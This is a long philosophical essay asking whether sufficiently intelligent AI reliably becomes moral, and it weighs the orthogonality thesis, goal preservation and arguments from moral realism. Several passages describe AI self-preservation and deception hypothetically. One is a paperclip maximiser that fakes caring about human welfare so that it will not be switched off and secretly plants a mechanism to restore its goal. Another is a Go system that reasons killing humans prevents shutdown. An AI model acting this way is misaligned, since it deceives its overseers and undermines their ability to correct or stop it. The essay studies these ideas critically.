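# Is there a level of intelligence above which AI systems reliably become moral?

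## What the claim says and what it would take for it to be true

Some philosophers and engineers expect that, above some level of intelligence, an artificial intelligence (AI) will reliably choose to act morally, whatever goals it started with. The idea has roots in Socrates, who argued that nobody does wrong knowingly, and Kant, who grounded moral agency in rationality. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), argues against the idea and calls it surprisingly common. It also appears outside academic philosophy. *Solace*, an essay by a consultant who spent years working with gifted children, describes the moral sensitivity of the most intelligent child in 10,000 and draws a parallel with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human intellectual ability. The essay illustrates the belief well, but an analogy with children is weak evidence for it.

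The claim matters because much of the worry about advanced AI depends on the assumption that it is false. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that if a superintelligence necessarily had good goals, nobody would need to fear harm from it. Otherwise, Dung writes in a summary of the paper, giving it good goals may be a hard engineering problem with a real chance of failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the most likely result of a rush to smarter-than-human AI is that it consumes the Earth for some purpose of its own and wipes out humanity in the process. Lawfare's review of the book replies that the risk depends on three unsettled questions, including how hard it is to align an AI with human values. A moral threshold would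 largely settle that question, because developers would get good conduct as a by-product of making AI capable enough.

Where the threshold lies matters as much as whether it exists. Dung notes that an AI might be able to overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, if it had an advantage in a few strategically important fields. If AI systems reliably become moral only at a much higher level of intelligence, they could overpower humanity before they reach it.

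### Defining the moral threshold

People who make the claim rarely give it an exact form. A workable definition starts from a class of agents. Let m(x) be the share of agents in the class, at intelligence level x, that act morally, and let e be a small tolerance for failure. The moral threshold is then the lowest level T such that

m(x) ≥ 1 − e for every x ≥ T.

With e = 0.01, the condition is that at least 99 in 100 agents act morally at T and at every level above it. A level at which agents behave well is therefore not a threshold if more intelligent agents behave badly. If no level satisfies the condition, the class has no moral threshold.

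"Intelligence" here means the ability to achieve goals in varied situations, whatever the goals are. If the definition also included wisdom or good judgement about which goals to pursue, the claim would be true by definition. It would also be useless for safety, because a system could be extremely powerful without counting as intelligent.

The definition leaves four things open, and people who seem to disagree about the claim have often just filled them in differently.

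The threshold claim depends partly on which agents it covers. Armstrong distinguishes agents that could exist in theory, agents that people could build, and agents that a particular team with particular methods will in fact build. The universal version of the claim covers all possible agents. It makes little sense to speak of a share of these agents, since they are unlimited in number and have no natural weighting. The universal version must therefore allow no exceptions, and a single possible immoral agent at some level pushes the threshold above that level. The typical version covers only nearly all the agents that people are likely to build, weighted by how likely each is to be built. Agents produced by present training methods, which include deliberate training for good behaviour, are a still narrower class. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) attribute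 the better alignment of today's more capable models largely to that training. If they are right, models with it and models without it could have quite different thresholds, or only one of the two groups could have a threshold at all.

Being "moral" can mean knowing which acts are right, sincerely judging that one ought to do them, or doing them, and an agent may do some of these without the others. Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. If it is true, a better reasoner may be better at finding them. Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Externalists think that motivation also requires something else, such as a desire to do right. The hard case for internalists is the amoralist, someone who can reason well about morality and is not moved by it.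 Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real examples. The threshold defined above concerns conduct, so an AI's excellent answers to ethical questions are evidence about whether it has reached the threshold only if its moral judgements affect how it acts.

The claim also needs a standard for "moral". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay from the effective altruism community, separates "human-friendly" behaviour from "benign" behaviour, which is whatever turns out to be morally best. The two could conflict. Dung allows that a morally adequate superintelligence might bring about human extinction if extinction were morally good. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) reports a similar argument that if advanced AIs will be more moral than people, people should not object when the AIs disregard primitive human values. Even with proof that superintelligent agents find the moral truth, someone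 relying on the threshold for safety would still need some reason to think that acting on that truth would be good for humans.

We must also choose how much reliability to require, and a tolerance that sounds strict may not be. With e = 0.01 and 100 agents whose characters are independent, the chance that all of them are moral is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Copies of one model are not independent because they share their goals, so a one per cent failure rate among models may mean a one per cent chance that a whole population of copies is bad. The definition also applies to agents rather than acts, so a system that behaves well on 999 occasions and seizes power on the thousandth is a failure.

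The last choice is how moral conduct changes as intelligence rises. If it appears in a single step, perhaps because agents above some level grasp a decisive argument, the threshold is at that step for any tolerance. If it rises gradually, the threshold depends on the tolerance. Suppose the immoral share starts at 100 per cent and halves with each unit of intelligence. The threshold is then about 3.3 units for a tolerance of one in ten, 10 for one in a thousand, and 20 for one in a million. If the immoral share instead levels off at two per cent, there is a threshold for a tolerance of five per cent but none for a tolerance of one per cent.

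The curve might also rise and then fall. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described a way this could happen: an AI in training mostly does what its makers want, but its slight deviations become large once it is smarter. Measurements taken only below the peak would look the same as a gradual rise. So a positive correlation between intelligence and morality over the range observed so far does not establish a threshold.

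### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

The best-known opposing claim is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that an agent's intelligence and its final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. According to the thesis, nearly every combination of intelligence and final goals is logically possible, including a superintelligence that wants only to count grains of sand or to maximise the number of paperclips.

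Bostrom admits some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception supports the threshold claim, because a goal such as making paperclips is simple and is not about the agent's own intelligence.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in any richer sense. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his own pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be superb at prediction and planning, which is all that intelligence means here. Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully comprehends them, an agent might lack the faculty for comprehending them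 and still excel at getting what it wants. *The domain of orthogonality* disputes this and argues that self-motivating moral truths would leave a large region of the graph empty. If that is right, and if grasping those truths takes a certain amount of intelligence and no other special faculty, the universal moral threshold lies at the edge of that region.

The universal version and the orthogonality thesis cannot both be true if, at every level of intelligence, some possible agent has bad goals and is in a position to gain by acting on them. This assumption is needed because the thesis is about goals and the threshold is about conduct, and an agent with bad goals might still behave well because it benefits from doing so. The assumption is easy to grant. Someone who accepts the thesis and still wants a universal threshold would have to show that no highly intelligent agent would gain from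 immoral conduct in any situation.

The thesis does not rule out the typical version of the claim. Bostrom says in a note that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that it does not follow that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal would be easy in practice. Even if agents with terrible goals are possible, nobody may ever build one. Dung accepts that someone who thinks a superintelligence would very likely, but not necessarily, be moral does not contradict the thesis "strictly speaking", even if the view goes against its spirit. Myers and Everett likewise describe the thesis as fully compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and moral alignment in practice.

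### Possible and likely

Readers often miss this gap, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* is largely a criticism of that mistake. The essay distinguishes three claims. The modest one is that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is theoretically possible. A stronger one is that there is a substantial chance of AI being hostile. The third, much bolder, is that intelligence and motivation are nearly independent, so an agent's intelligence tells you almost nothing about what it wants. Someone who holds this bold claim, and notes that only a small fraction of possible motivations are compatible with human survival, will conclude that AI is almost certain to be dangerous. The essay objects that people assert one of the stronger claims and, when challenged, defend only the modest one.

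It offers little evidence that the confusion is widespread. In one poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply that intelligence and goals are unrelated or only extremely weakly related. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. But the logical point does not depend on the polls. We can learn very little about how often people would build an immoral superintelligence from an argument that one could exist.

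The essay then lists ways intelligence and good motives might go together in practice. Developers overwhelmingly want human-compatible AI, and it may be no harder to build than any other kind. Or the most practical way to build AI may be to copy evolved brains, including their motives. Or it may be impossible to model social behaviour well without some real sense of social responsibility. Any of these could make the typical version true or nearly true without refuting Bostrom. The essay takes no position on how probable they are.

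The distinction also limits the optimist, because compatibility with the orthogonality thesis does little to show that the typical version is true. Its defender still has to explain why the agents that people build will mostly have good goals. Armstrong describes the thesis's relevance for AI designers as mainly a warning that high intelligence is not enough to guarantee good goals. That description is fair, since the thesis rules out a guarantee but does not settle how likely good goals are.

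### What people expect of intelligent machines

Ordinary people expect smarter machines to be more moral. Myers and Everett ran nine pre-registered studies with about 3,900 participants in the United Kingdom, all recruited online. In some studies, separate groups read about an agent of either low or high intelligence. In others, the same participants rated an agent, read that a breakthrough had made it far more intelligent, and rated it again. The agent was an AI, usually called OmegaAI, though five of the studies also used a man called Tom.

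In the two most relevant studies, 2a and 2b, participants were told to understand intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, which is close to Bostrom's definition. They rated moral competence and moral motivation separately. The competence questions covered whether the agent knew moral norms, could predict good and bad outcomes, and could justify its acts. The motivation questions covered whether it cared about avoiding harm, wanted to help others, and was fair. The table gives mean ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, with the less intelligent agent before the arrow and the more intelligent one after it.

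| Study and rating | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, morality (separate groups) | 2.55 → 3.49 | 4.25 → 4.85 |
| 1b, morality (before and after) | 2.43 → 3.54 | 3.99 → 4.22 |
| 2a, moral competence (separate groups) | 2.08 → 4.01 | 3.05 → 5.64 |
| 2a, moral motivation (separate groups) | 2.77 → 4.03 | 3.79 → 4.65 |
| 2b, moral competence (before and after) | 2.22 → 4.73 | 3.22 → 5.63 |
| 2b, moral motivation (before and after) | 2.76 → 4.51 | 3.94 → 4.78 |

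Competence rose more than motivation, but both increased. In study 2b, motivation rose more for the AI than for the human. When participants in study 3 were asked directly how much a leap in intelligence would change an agent, they again expected both competence and motivation to increase. They also expected the more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. In one pilot study, participants' trust in the AI fell slightly after its intelligence increased.

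However, the participants did not quite believe in a moral threshold. Myers and Everett also asked them to rate the AI's morality relative to an average person's, from −3 to 3. In the pilot studies and in studies 1a and 1b, participants placed even the highly intelligent AI below the average person. Two of those pilots described an AI on its way to superintelligence, which scored −0.77 and −1.11. The highly intelligent AI was rated about level with the average person in study 2a and slightly above in 2b. People seem to expect AI to become gradually more moral as it becomes more intelligent, but expect a superintelligent machine to be only about as moral as the average person.

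The size of the effect is uncertain. A before-and-after design can encourage participants to change their ratings, although the studies with separate groups found an effect in the same direction. The fairness question was partly about being unbiased and impartial, which some participants may have read as a skill. All the answers concern short descriptions of imaginary agents, and nearly all come from British participants. The studies measure what people believe, and Myers and Everett say that the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public thinks. They worry that people who assume smarter AI is automatically safer may stop demanding the safety work that makes current systems behave well.

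### Four routes from intelligence to morality

A defender of the threshold has to explain how intelligence would lead to moral conduct, and there are four main proposals. The first is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is right and be moved to do it. The second is that anyone who acts for reasons must, to be consistent, respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. The third is that the learning process that makes a system intelligent also gives it good values. The fourth is that capable agents do better by cooperating with others than by exploiting them, and so have reason to follow moral rules.

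## Whether a highly intelligent agent can have immoral goals and keep them

If the first two routes work, there is a level of intelligence above which all possible agents are moral. This universal claim is false if immoral agents could exist at every level of intelligence.

Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. Like Bostrom, he makes exceptions for goals about the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for the agent to handle, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He argues for the claim first for agents that could exist in theory, then for human-level AI, and finally for superhuman AI.

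### Agents that could exist in theory

Armstrong begins with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI receives observations and a numerical reward from its environment. It considers every computable hypothesis about how the environment works, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and drops those that its observations contradict. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Armstrong describes it as the best possible reward maximiser, up to a finite constant. The procedure is the same whatever the reward is for, so AIXI would pursue a reward tied to the number of paperclips as skilfully as one tied to the number of patients cured.

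No computer could run AIXI, and its computable approximations need enormous resources. AIXI also allows a narrower range of goals than the argument suggests. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, notes that one of these approximations can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. The design would be hard to adapt to the goal of creating huge diamonds in the outside world. So AIXI does not show that every goal is compatible with great intelligence. But it still counts against the universal version, because an agent that cares only about its reward signal has no concern for the people who might interrupt it.

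Armstrong moves from impossible agents to ones that could exist in our world by imagining an AIXI-like "super-agent" with unlimited resources, which must design and train a real-world AI to serve its goals. The super-agent would use its vast intelligence to find the most effective design. Armstrong thinks it does not matter that the super-agent cannot exist, because the AI it would design can.

Anyone who denies the thesis for some goal G must say that even this designer would fail. According to Armstrong, they must also say that a human society with a strong motive, huge resources and a million years could not design an efficient algorithm with goal G, and that no alien society could either. They must say that no reinforcement learning (training by reward) or evolutionary pressure could produce one. Finally, they must say that a well-resourced society determined to achieve G would fail,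 because if it succeeded, the society itself would be a capable agent with that goal. Armstrong thinks this last claim conflicts with everything we know about human nature. It is hard to believe for immoral goals, because well-organised societies have pursued terrible aims and achieved them.

The super-agent thought experiment cannot show that immoral goals place no limit on an agent's intelligence. The super-agent would find the best real-world agent for goal G, but the best one might not be very good. If immoral goals did limit intelligence, the super-agent could not design an agent that exceeded the limit. The thought experiment still shows how many different methods of building such an agent would have to fail if there were a limit.

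### Human-level and superhuman AI

Armstrong's main argument about human-level AI is that people who could build such an AI could give it any goal that a person has ever had. This is clearest if the AI is a digital copy of a person's brain. To show how varied people are, he cites religious saints, serial killers, and the many people who used to enjoy public torture and executions. If digital copies of immoral people are possible, the universal threshold must be higher than the intelligence of the cleverest immoral human.

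Some AI designs also keep the goal separate from everything else. An agent built around a utility function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes, plans and predicts in the same way whatever the function is, so its designers could simply replace one function with another. Neural networks have no such replaceable part, so Armstrong suggests ways of adding goals from outside. For example, a simple subroutine could check progress towards G and punish or erase the rest of the system if it fell behind, much as a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task. The subroutine would not need to be intelligent, but this works only as long as the rest of the system cannot disable it, so the method is less convincing for an AI far above the human level.

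Armstrong thinks the orthogonality thesis is most vulnerable when applied to superhuman AI, because the process that produces a superintelligence, such as repeated self-improvement, might be unable to produce some goals. He calls this "incompleteness" if no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals in certain large categories, and "convergence" if all of them would have one of a small set of goals.

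Armstrong argues against convergence on the grounds that designers with immoral goals would try to prevent it. They would program the AI not to care about morality and use every available trick to stop its goals from drifting. Convergence would have to happen despite these efforts, even if the designers knew about it in advance. Armstrong also asks why a failed attempt to give an AI a goal should lead to one particular goal instead. Accidents and faulty programming would more naturally produce a wider range of goals than the designers intended. He admits that these points are less effective against incompleteness, since some kinds of goals might be impossible for an AI to have.

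He then imagines an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that best achieved G. The combined system would be a superintelligence with that goal. A defender of the threshold might reply that a sufficiently intelligent oracle would care how people used its answers and refuse some questions. This reply assumes that skill at prediction is enough to make a system care about morality, even if it has no other goals, which is harder to believe than the claim that a superintelligent agent would become moral.

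Even a moral superintelligence could serve bad ends. Armstrong suggests that it might agree to pursue an immoral goal for one day in return for something good enough afterwards. Its owner could then switch it off without keeping the bargain and make the same deal with a fresh copy the next day. A large group of AIs, each below the supposed threshold, could also work together closely enough to be very capable as a whole, and a threshold for individual agents would not make such a group moral.

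These arguments are about what is possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that they count only against a needlessly strong form of convergence, which allows no exceptions. The essay adds that an undiscovered law could connect intelligence with motivation, just as the law of gravity would have looked wildly improbable to anyone who guessed it long before its discovery. Such a law is conceivable, but that is no reason to believe it exists. Armstrong himself says that his arguments make the orthogonality thesis more likely to hold for agents people could build, but do not prove it.

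### Being paid to make paperclips

The strong form of the orthogonality thesis holds that an immoral superintelligence is not only possible but need not be badly handicapped by its goal. As Arbital states it, an agent with a given goal need be no more complicated, inefficient or defective than the goal itself requires.

Suppose aliens offer to pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would ask ordinary practical questions about how many paperclips a given plan would produce and how to find a plan that produces a lot of them. We would also remember to eat, and would do scientific research if it led to better paperclip factories.

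An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake would look for the plan it expects to produce the most paperclips. We would look for the same plan if we were paid for each paperclip. Since the planning problem is the same, if a superintelligence could solve it for pay, another could presumably solve it just as well because it wanted the paperclips. The goal does have to be achievable. For example, no one could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however much they were paid.

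The strong form of the orthogonality thesis would be false if holding a bad goal made an agent less capable. For example, an agent might keep wanting paperclips only if some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they are. If the same defect made it a worse planner, an agent without the defect that was paid to make paperclips would do better at making them. According to Arbital, it would also count against the thesis if agents with bad goals had special difficulty ensuring that they, or the successors they design, keep pursuing those goals.

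But a loss of capability would not necessarily create a moral threshold. If an immoral goal made an agent five per cent less efficient, a little extra computing power would make up the difference, and there could still be immoral agents at every level of intelligence. A universal threshold would require a disadvantage so large that no amount of extra resources could lift an immoral agent past a certain level. In the comments on the Arbital article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimates how a small disadvantage would affect a race between two projects. If their productivity varies at random by a typical factor of two, a project with a five per cent disadvantage still has about a 48 per cent chance of being more productive.

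The most general argument for orthogonality is that there are so many possible minds that some of them must want paperclips. Arbital considers the objection that this proves too much, because it would also show that some superintelligence believes that 2 + 2 = 5. The number of possible minds is a weak argument on its own, since that belief might prevent a mind from being superintelligent. The paperclip example is better because wanting paperclips doesn't spoil an agent's predictions the way false arithmetic does. An agent can work out what a plan will lead to without first deciding whether the result is good. Even if there are moral truths, an agent could ignore them and still predict correctly, unless knowing a moral truth is enough to change what it wants.

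### Why an agent would keep its goals

An agent might start with an immoral goal and give it up as it becomes more intelligent. The main argument against this is that the agent would use its current goal to decide whether to change that goal.

Arbital illustrates this with Gandhi, who does not want people to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill. Gandhi knows what the pill does, so he predicts that he will murder people if he takes it. That future is terrible by his current values, so he refuses the pill, even though he would be happy with the result after taking it.

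The same reasoning applies to a paperclip maximiser that considers becoming moral. Let G be its present goal and H the moral goal. Let V(keep) be the number of paperclips it expects if it keeps G, and V(switch) the number it expects if it adopts H. It will change its goal only if

V(switch) > V(keep).

An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips would decide whether to adopt another goal, H, by comparing how many paperclips it would make with and without H. Pursuing H will usually result in fewer paperclips, so the agent will usually have no reason to adopt H, even if it understands H perfectly.

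Bostrom regards goal preservation as in some ways more fundamental than self-preservation. Software can make exact copies of itself, so an agent might not mind losing one copy if another kept pursuing its goal. He limits the argument to final goals, since an intelligent agent will change its instrumental goals whenever it finds a better method.

If the argument is right, greater intelligence makes goals more stable, because a more intelligent agent is better at predicting what a change to its goals would do and at preventing it. A badly designed AI would therefore be less likely to lose its bad goals as it became more intelligent. The argument applies equally to good goals, so a moral agent would have the same reason to stay moral.

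The argument that an intelligent agent would keep its goals depends on the agent having a definite final goal, using that goal to choose changes to itself, and being able to predict what those changes will do. An agent with vague or conflicting goals might have no fixed standard for rejecting a change.

### When an agent has reason to change

Bostrom lists four reasons why even an agent with a definite goal might change it. The agent may benefit if others see that it has a different goal. Others may have preferences about its goals that it wants to satisfy or frustrate. It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Finally, storing part of a goal may take more resources than that part is worth.

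*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) concentrates on dealings with other agents. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) In one example, Alice can be nice or mean to the AGI, which promises to reward her if she is nice. Alice is mean because she foresees that the AGI will gain nothing by rewarding her once she has been nice. This leaves the AGI worse off than if it could have committed itself to keeping the promise. It can solve the problem by changing its utility function so that it strongly dislikes breaking its word, and letting Alice see the change.

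According to Miller and colleagues, an agent will usually have reason to make such a change only if it expects the change to serve its old goal better, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. They call this a violation of "strong" orthogonality, meaning that some combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible in some environments. Arbital's strong form is instead about whether a goal makes an agent harder to build.

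These exceptions give only limited support to the idea of a moral threshold. The agent adopts whichever goals most effectively influence others, and these may include a desire for costly revenge as well as a dislike of breaking promises. Its incentive to change goals also depends on the balance of power. Miller and colleagues say that an AGI far more powerful than any other agent need not worry about how others treat it, and that the full orthogonality thesis then applies. If greater intelligence brings greater power, it can therefore remove the incentive to change goals.

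An earlier change might last, though. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that gives weight to human welfare while it is still weak, so that its programmers will not turn it off. By the time it is strong enough to kill everyone, it no longer wants to. But its earlier self may have secretly planted a mechanism to restore the old goal, so it spends considerable resources looking for one. A real AGI in this position would have reason to plant such a mechanism, or to fake the change entirely, if it could avoid being caught.

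### The ability to question goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that an AI clever enough to outwit humanity should also be clever enough to question its goals. They think people who warn about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. In the claim that a superintelligence would be beyond human control, it means general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. In the claim that a superintelligence could have any goal, it means only skill at achieving given goals. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense, but deny that the two together make a sound argument.

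Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary Go-playing system called AlphaGo+++. People who think a highly intelligent agent can keep immoral goals accept that this system could realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. But they do not expect it to realise that some goals are better than others, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary. An ordinary chess program is harmless because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to think about things outside the game, such as its power supply, its opponents and its own survival. They ask why it would consider these things but never whether the game is worth winning.

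They consider four explanations. An intelligent agent might be unable to reflect on its goals, or it might be able to but never do so. It might reflect on its goals but never revise them, or revise them but fail to act on the new ones. They reply that all four conflict with experience, since humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals and would act on whatever goals it had. He is unsure how often it would reflect, but he thinks it would rarely or never revise its final goals, because it would judge any proposed revision by the goals it already had.

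He also points out that being able to consider a statement is different from believing it. A superintelligence could easily consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe that it is. Something similar may apply to "keeping a promise is better than not keeping it, everything else being equal". If "better" means "leads to more Go victories", the statement is false, and an intelligent Go player will reject it. If "better" means something else, the system may agree with the statement and still not care.

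Dung makes the same reply more simply, saying that a superintelligence would probably be able to reconsider its goals but might have no motive to change them. In his summary of the paper, he compares the superintelligence to someone who wants their football team to win. Changing that goal could lead them to join the other side, which would make their original team less likely to win.

These replies deal with the charge that the line is arbitrary. AlphaGo+++ could understand every thought on Müller and Cannon's list. Some of the supposedly inaccessible ones, such as the thought that world domination may cause suffering, are largely matters of fact that a superintelligence would be well placed to know. AlphaGo+++ would leave these thoughts out of its plans because they do not help it win.

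But the replies assume that the agent judges everything by a fixed final goal, which is part of what Müller and Cannon question. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal by some more fundamental standard, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He now admits "a bit of circularity" in this answer, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible. He also accepts that his reasoning would mostly fail if there were objective moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and be compelled to act on.

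Even so, Müller and Cannon offer little support for the universal version. They grant that a superintelligence could be skilled only at achieving the goals it is given, although they doubt that it could understand the world well enough to be an existential threat. They also warn that highly capable AI of this kind could do significant damage. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, they accept that an agent can be highly intelligent and immoral.

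### Human beings who change their final goals

Human experience is still evidence that intelligent agents don't always keep their final goals. People convert to religions, lose interest in money and come to care about strangers. They often believe they have found something better to want, rather than a better way to get what they wanted before.

Dung offers two replies. The first is that human final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. This is not very convincing, because people go on hunger strike for causes they adopted as adults. And if every change of values counts as a new way of satisfying a basic drive, no evidence could show that a final goal had changed. The second reply is that AI may be different, because the goals of many current systems seem to come from a process separate from their reasoning. That is plausible,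 but the answer then depends on how people build AI, which we cannot settle with the argument from goal preservation.

Häggström explains human flexibility about goals as a kind of confusion. People do not know clearly what their final goals are, or whether they have any, so they try out different ones and are easily influenced. Bostrom likewise suggests that people let their goals drift partly because they do not know precisely what those goals are. By contrast, Häggström compares a single-minded superintelligence to a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

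The stability of an AI's goals may depend on how clear those goals are, as well as on how intelligent it is. An AI with precise goals and full knowledge of its own workings might never change them. One with vague, conflicting goals might change them as often as people do. Such changes don't necessarily lead towards morality, since some people become more cruel or selfish as they get older, and some of them feel they have learned something by it.

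### Petersen's case for a "superethical" superintelligence

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tries to show that changes in vague goals would lead towards morality. He starts by noting that even "maximise paperclips" is vague. It leaves open whether the AI should count staples, paperclips too small to hold paper, or paperclips that nobody can use because the AI has turned everyone into paperclips. Programmers could not settle every detail in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal is.

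Petersen argues that an AI can learn a final goal by using coherence as its standard, meaning how well all its beliefs and goals fit together. This is a reply to the objection that final goals cannot be learned. If the AI corrects its goal by some deeper standard, the objection goes, that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no deeper standard, the change is arbitrary and the AI has not learned anything. Petersen's reply is that coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. For instance, it rules out a goal that both demands and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres long.

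He then argues that a coherent agent must cooperate with its future selves. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street about Hortense, who, like the man in Parfit's example, does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. But she knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to force her future self to go, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference.

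Software can be copied, split and rewritten, so an AI would see no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor that carries on its goals. Petersen argues that the AI would also see itself as related to its human designers in the same way, and would interpret its goal in light of theirs. An AI designed to make paperclips would make useful ones, because its designers wanted them for holding paper. If its designer was a mad scientist who wanted to destroy humanity, it would see that she too had inherited purposes from other people, and would consider everyone's goals rather than hers alone. Petersen thinks that forming one's own goals by reconciling the goals of all creatures plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

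The weakest step in the argument is the one from successors back to designers. An agent has a reason to make its successors share its goals, because they will affect how far those goals are achieved, but it has no similar reason to adopt the goals of whoever made it. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, and many of them know this and use contraception anyway. An AI could likewise understand exactly why its designers wanted paperclips without sharing their reasons. The argument works better for an AI that is uncertain about its goal and already takes its designers' intentions as the best guide to it, but then the designers have already supplied much of its morality.

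Coherence alone does not require moral goals. Petersen acknowledges the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible. He hopes to strengthen the argument by adding the beliefs about personal identity that any superintelligence would have, but a coherent Caligula could accept that the line between persons is blurred and still want all of them to suffer.

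Petersen also makes an exception for simple goals. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and if the goal of making as many as possible were enough to produce a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". His argument therefore supports at most the typical version of the claim. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be superethical at about 30 per cent, partly because the argument depends on several plausible claims all being true. Six independent claims that are each 82 per cent likely, for example, have about a 30 per cent chance of all being true.

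### Agents with limited computing power

The best support for goal preservation comes from models of idealised agents, whereas real agents have limited memory and computing power. In the simplest formal models, agents cannot modify themselves. Researchers have also studied "tiling agents", which reason about themselves and build successors with the same goals. According to Arbital, the computing time of the latest of these models in early 2017 was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. For example, if a statement of size n takes 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps, one of size 5 takes about 4 billion steps and one of size 6 takes about 18 billion billion.

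Arbital argues that these models work for any goal, and that nothing suggests efficient versions are possible only for moral goals. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks morality is the only stable goal, but it does not show that efficient versions with arbitrary goals exist. As one commenter on the article observes, the Gandhi argument shows that agents will try to preserve their goals, not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so.

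Christiano thinks the only robust argument for orthogonality concerns agents with unlimited resources, and he describes ways orthogonality might fail for agents with limited resources. A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which are good at spreading themselves whether or not they serve its overall goal. If suppressing them takes constant effort, an agent that only wants to expand its influence could avoid that effort and have an advantage. It may also be impractical to train powerful agents to pursue anything except what they can sense directly, such as a reward signal.

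These doubts give little support to the universal version, because agents that survived such pressures could still be immoral. The doubts matter more for predicting what real AI systems will become. Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an AI's goal as moving through a space of possible goals until it settles. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if intelligence leads every agent to the one true morality. There might also be a moderate number of places where it could settle, and designers would then need to start the AI near a good one. Christiano worries that there may be no good one to aim for, because he thinks human values are more likely than making paperclips to be among the goals that a powerful agent cannot keep.

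## Whether knowing what is right would make an AI do it

An agent that judges every change to itself by whether it serves its current goal has little reason to become moral. That reasoning fails if learning certain truths, most plausibly moral ones, is enough to change what an agent wants. An AI intelligent enough to discover that killing people is wrong would then have to care about that, whatever goal it started with.

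### The chain of conditions

The argument is a chain with four links:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent will discover them.
3. Discovering them gives the agent a motive to act on them.
4. That motive outweighs the agent's other motives.

Häggström (2019) identified the first three links in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*. He repeated them in his 2021 reply to Müller and Cannon, where he calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. His third condition, that knowing the true morality compels an agent to act on it, covers both the third and fourth links. We separate them here because a person can feel some reluctance to steal and still do it.

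Häggström calls the second condition "moral cognitivism", but philosophers usually use that name for the view that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false. Someone can accept that view and still think nobody will ever find out which moral beliefs are true.

The conclusion does not follow if any step in the argument fails. As Häggström notes, Müller and Cannon's Go-playing AI could know that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments and still not care. Telling it that the Ten Commandments are the true morality would help only if learning this changed what it wanted.

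The probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first link multiplied by the probability of each later link, given the links before it. If each of the four links is 90 per cent likely, the chain is about 66 per cent likely. If each is 70 per cent likely, it is about 24 per cent likely.

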